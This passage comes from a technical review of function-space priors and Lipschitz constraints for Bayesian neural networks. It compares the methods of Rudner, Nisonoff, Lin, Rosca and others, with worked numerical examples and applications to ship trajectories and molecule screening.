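where f_w lists the network's outputs at the chosen inputs, and μ and K are the GP's mean and covariance there. It then fits a Gaussian around this peak, using the curvature to set its width. The penalty is finite at any finite set of inputs where K is invertible. But with a squared-exponential kernel and a ReLU network, it grows without limit as the inputs get closer together, because the functions the network computes have corners and the kernel is infinitely smooth. The method also describes the posterior around only one of its many peaks.

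### Turning a preference into a weight prior

The same kind of penalty can define a distribution over weights. Rudner, Kapoor and colleagues (2023), in *Function-Space Regularization in Neural Networks*, start with an isotropic Gaussian prior and choose a set of inputs, which they call context points. They then update the prior as if they had observed an output of zero at every context point, with Gaussian noise. Bayes' rule gives a new distribution over the weights:

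log p̂(w) = −(a/2) f_wᵀ K⁻¹ f_w − (b/2) ‖w‖² + constant

Here f_w is the vector of one class's scores at the context points, and every other class has a similar term. The values of a and b set the strength of the two preferences. This distribution becomes the prior for the real data.

The noise is correlated between context points, with covariance K = HHᵀ + I, where each row of H contains a fixed network's features for one context point. Suppose two context points have feature vectors of length 1 with a similarity of 0.9, so K has 2 on the diagonal and 0.9 elsewhere. Then f_wᵀK⁻¹f_w is 0.69 if both scores are 1, and 1.82 if one is 1 and the other is −1. The prior therefore favours similar scores for inputs with similar features.

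Unlike the Mercer density, this density always has a finite integral, because it is an ordinary Gaussian multiplied by the new factor, which never exceeds 1. But it most favours a function that is zero at every context point, which in a classifier means equal probabilities for all classes. That is sensible for inputs unlike the training data. If the context points are slightly altered training images, the penalty also lowers the confidence of correct predictions there.

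Rudner and colleagues report near-perfect detection of images from unfamiliar classes, better calibrated confidence and better accuracy when the test data differ from the training data. The method fixes the variance of each weight at a tiny value, such as 10⁻²⁰, so the networks they test are effectively deterministic. It therefore acts as a regulariser for ordinary training and does not average over a posterior.

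### Priors on one prediction at a time

Sometimes a modeller has a rough idea of the right output but no view on smoothness. Nisonoff, Wang and Listgarten (2022), in *Augmenting Neural Networks with Priors on Function Values*, combine such a guess with the prediction of a Bayesian neural network. If the network predicts μ₁ with standard deviation σ₁, and the guess is μ₂ with standard deviation σ₂, the combined prediction is

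(μ₁/σ₁² + μ₂/σ₂²) / (1/σ₁² + 1/σ₂²)

For example, suppose the guess is 0 with standard deviation 1, and the network predicts 3. If the network's standard deviation is 0.1, as it might be near the data, the combined prediction is 2.97. If it is 2, the combined prediction is 0.6. Nisonoff and colleagues apply this to protein properties, where even a guess of zero helps because heavily mutated proteins rarely fold properly. Their method treats every input separately, so it can't express the belief that two similar inputs should get similar outputs.

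Noise-contrastive priors, proposed by Hafner and colleagues, add a training term that makes the network uncertain away from the training data. Sun and colleagues consider these priors too limited to help a network continue a pattern beyond its data. The added term can also work against robustness. If its inputs are slightly noisy photographs, it makes the classifier less certain about images whose labels should not change.

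Predictive complexity priors compare the network's predictions with those of a simpler reference model, such as the same network with a layer removed. The modeller puts a prior on the size of the difference, and a change of variables converts that prior into one on the parameters. The resulting prior favours simplicity relative to the reference model, so it favours smoothness only if the reference is smooth. If the reference ignores its input, the prior favours the constant classifier.

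*Function-Space Regularization for Deep Bayesian Classification* (Lin, Watson and colleagues, 2023) places a Dirichlet prior on a classifier's predicted class probabilities. The method draws several predictions for an input and fits a Dirichlet distribution to them, which describes their average and how much they vary. Training penalises the divergence between this distribution and the prior. The prior can be uniform, so that every list of class probabilities is equally likely, or it can come from a GP or a random forest.

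The uniform prior becomes much stronger as the number of classes grows. With ten classes, it gives a 2% chance that any class has a probability above one half. With 100 classes, the chance is about 10⁻²⁸. This may explain why Lin and colleagues saw clear benefits on corrupted CIFAR-10 images but only for the stronger corruptions on CIFAR-100. Their ResNet-18 was slightly less accurate on clean images with this prior.

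On rotated handwritten digits, the Dirichlet prior improved the predicted probabilities but left the error rate unchanged. This fits the penalty, which sums a separate term for each input and does not compare the outputs for neighbouring inputs. Lin and colleagues also report greater robustness to adversarial attacks of varying strength. That claim needs independent testing, since *Attacking Bayes* traced similar claims about Bayesian networks to faulty attacks.

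### Limiting the slope by construction

An architecture can rule out steep functions entirely. If every layer has a spectral norm of at most 1 and the nonlinearity is ReLU or tanh, the product bound guarantees that the whole network has a Lipschitz constant L of at most 1. Multiplying the output by a fixed constant sets a different limit. Training data can outweigh a Gaussian prior's preference for small weights, but it cannot make the network exceed this limit.

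The limit also holds after posterior averaging. If every network in the posterior has a Lipschitz constant of at most L, so does their average score. The guarantee therefore doesn't depend on accurate posterior sampling, unlike the other Bayesian arguments for robustness.

Spectral normalisation enforces the limit by dividing each weight matrix W by its spectral norm. To estimate the norm, the algorithm multiplies a vector by W and then by its transpose, rescales it to length 1, and repeats. The vector gradually turns towards the direction that W stretches most.

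Spectral normalisation divides each weight matrix by its largest stretch, which can make the network very flat in other directions. In a wide layer with independent Gaussian weights and as many outputs as inputs, the typical stretch is half the largest. ReLU reduces it by a further factor of √2. After ten normalised layers, a small change in the input typically changes the hidden values by only 0.00003 times as much, although the bound allows a factor of 1. Almost all functions drawn from a Gaussian weight prior with spectral normalisation would therefore be nearly constant.

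Orthogonal layers avoid this by requiring WᵀW = I, which preserves the length of every vector. ReLU would still lose information, so these networks often use a nonlinearity that sorts the hidden values in pairs, which also preserves length. Small changes keep their full size through a stack of such layers until the final layer reduces the hidden values to class scores.

Rosca, Weber and colleagues (2020), in *A case for new neural network smoothness constraints*, describe a more general way to exclude constant functions, which is to bound the change in output from both sides:

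K₁ ‖x − x′‖ ≤ ‖f(x) − f(x′)‖ ≤ K₂ ‖x − x′‖

With K₁ above zero, different inputs must give different outputs. A single class score can't satisfy this for images, because a continuous function from many dimensions to one always gives some different inputs the same value. The hidden features can satisfy it, leaving the final layer to discard whatever doesn't matter for the label. Rosca and colleagues cite networks that put a GP on top of spectrally normalised features and match standard methods for detecting unfamiliar inputs. A smooth final layer doesn't guarantee a smooth network if the features beneath it are steep.

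The main practical advantage of a known L is that it gives a certificate for each image. Researchers often count a CIFAR-10 image as certified if the classifier labels it correctly and no change to the image within a Euclidean distance of 36/255, or 0.14, can alter that label. With L = 1, this requires a margin of at least 0.20. The 1-Lipschitz network that Brau and colleagues examined in 2026 meets this requirement on their example image. The drawback is some loss of clean accuracy. On CIFAR-10, the small 1-Lipschitz network of Béthune and colleagues was about six percentage points less accurate than the ordinary network of Yang and colleagues.

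*Principles of Lipschitz continuity in neural networks* (Luo, 2025) reviews extensions of these methods to convolutions, transformers and language models. Making convolutions orthogonal requires special methods, and transformers need a modified form of attention because the slope of standard attention is unbounded.

### The case against uniform limits

Rosca and colleagues argue that such limits don't account for the data or the task. Photographs fill a tiny part of the space of possible images, but a global limit requires the same smoothness everywhere, including where no input will occur. Limiting each layer separately is also stricter than limiting the network as a whole. Because the product bound is so loose, the layer limits exclude many networks whose overall slope is acceptable.

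They illustrate this with two interlocking crescents of points in the plane. A four-layer network with spectral normalisation and L = 1 separated the crescents badly, while an unconstrained network did well. So did a network trained with a gradient penalty, which adds

λ E[(‖∇f(x)‖² − K²)²]

to the loss, where the average runs over inputs near the data and K is the desired slope. This network had layers with much larger spectral norms, and it was smooth mainly around the training points. A gradient penalty gives up the certificate, because it checks the slope only at sampled inputs.

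The spectrally normalised network did much better when Rosca and colleagues raised L to 10 or stretched the data. Both changes allow larger differences in score between the crescents, and so more confident predictions. This fits Béthune and colleagues' view that the default scale of the cross-entropy loss causes much of the damage. The experiment is therefore good evidence that L must suit the data, but weaker evidence that a global limit is a mistake. *On discretisation drift and smoothness regularisation in neural network training* (2023) repeats the argument and describes a similar need to avoid making spectral normalisation too strong in reinforcement learning.

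A harder objection to answer is that pixel distance is a poor measure of similarity, which is also a problem for GP lengthscales. Rosca and colleagues would prefer to measure smoothness in a learned feature space, where images of cats lie close to images of dogs. But a certificate in feature space gives no guarantee about small changes to the pixels unless the features are smooth functions of the pixels.

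Smoothness also depends on how the network is trained. In one experiment, two networks trained on MNIST with different learning rates had the same test accuracy but differed in smoothness, so the same constraint could have little effect on one and severely restrict the other.

### Recent uses

*Function-Space Priors for Bayesian Neural ODEs with Application to Vessel Trajectory Prediction* (Lee, Koo and Kim, 2026) uses a network to compute how fast a ship's position, speed and heading are changing, and a numerical solver to add up these changes and predict the ship's path. A GP prior on the path would be intractable, so the paper puts a GP penalty on the rates of change at a fixed set of measurement points. As in Rudner and colleagues' method, the penalty multiplies an ordinary weight prior by a new factor, which avoids the infinite divergence.

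A new network with 32 hidden units was fitted to each of 40 test trajectories, using about 5 to 10 past observations. The average position error over the next ten minutes was 2.66 km, compared with 3.03 km for a Gaussian weight prior. The gain in accuracy is uncertain because errors varied widely between trajectories, and the likelihood was no better. Placing the measurement points near turns and changes of speed worked better than spreading them over typical states.

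Smooth rates of change don't guarantee a stable prediction. If the Lipschitz constant of the rates is 0.5 per minute, a small error in the starting state can grow by a factor of up to e⁵ (about 150) in ten minutes. Lee, Koo and Kim acknowledge that their penalty is weaker than a prior on the path.

In *Pretrained Joint Predictions for Scalable Batch Bayesian Optimization of Molecular Designs*, Wang-Henderson, Kaufman and colleagues (2025) learn the function prior from examples. They train a "prior network" to reproduce draws from a GP, with a random input z determining which draw. They then freeze it and add a second network, which learns from the real data to correct the first. Changing z gives a different function, so the model can produce many joint predictions without sampling weights.

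They used this model to choose which drug molecules to test next, from a pool of 46,000, each described by 768 learned features. It found a molecule as potent as a greedy baseline's best in up to five times fewer rounds. The benchmark favours the method, since about 33,000 of the molecules were synthetic and had labels drawn from a GP. But on a real collection of molecules, Wang-Henderson and colleagues report finding potent ones in up to ten times fewer rounds.

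The table shows the scale of these tests and whether each method relates the outputs at neighbouring inputs, which a belief about robustness requires.

| Method | Scale | Relates neighbouring inputs? |
|---|---|---|
| Functional variational inference | 241,600 rows, 100 hidden units | Yes, at the measurement points |
| Regularised KL | MNIST and FashionMNIST | Yes, at the measurement points |
| Dirichlet function prior | CIFAR-100, ResNet-18 | No |
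| GP penalty on rates of change | 40 trajectories, 32 hidden units | Yes, at the measurement points |
| Pretrained prior network | 46,000 molecules, 768 features | Yes, as far as it reproduces the GP |
| Spectral normalisation | High-resolution image generators | Yes, everywhere |

Spectral normalisation has worked at the largest scale in image generators, where it is used mainly to keep training stable. There it often constrains the discriminator, the network that classifies images as real or generated. Achieving certified robustness in a classifier is a much harder test of the method.
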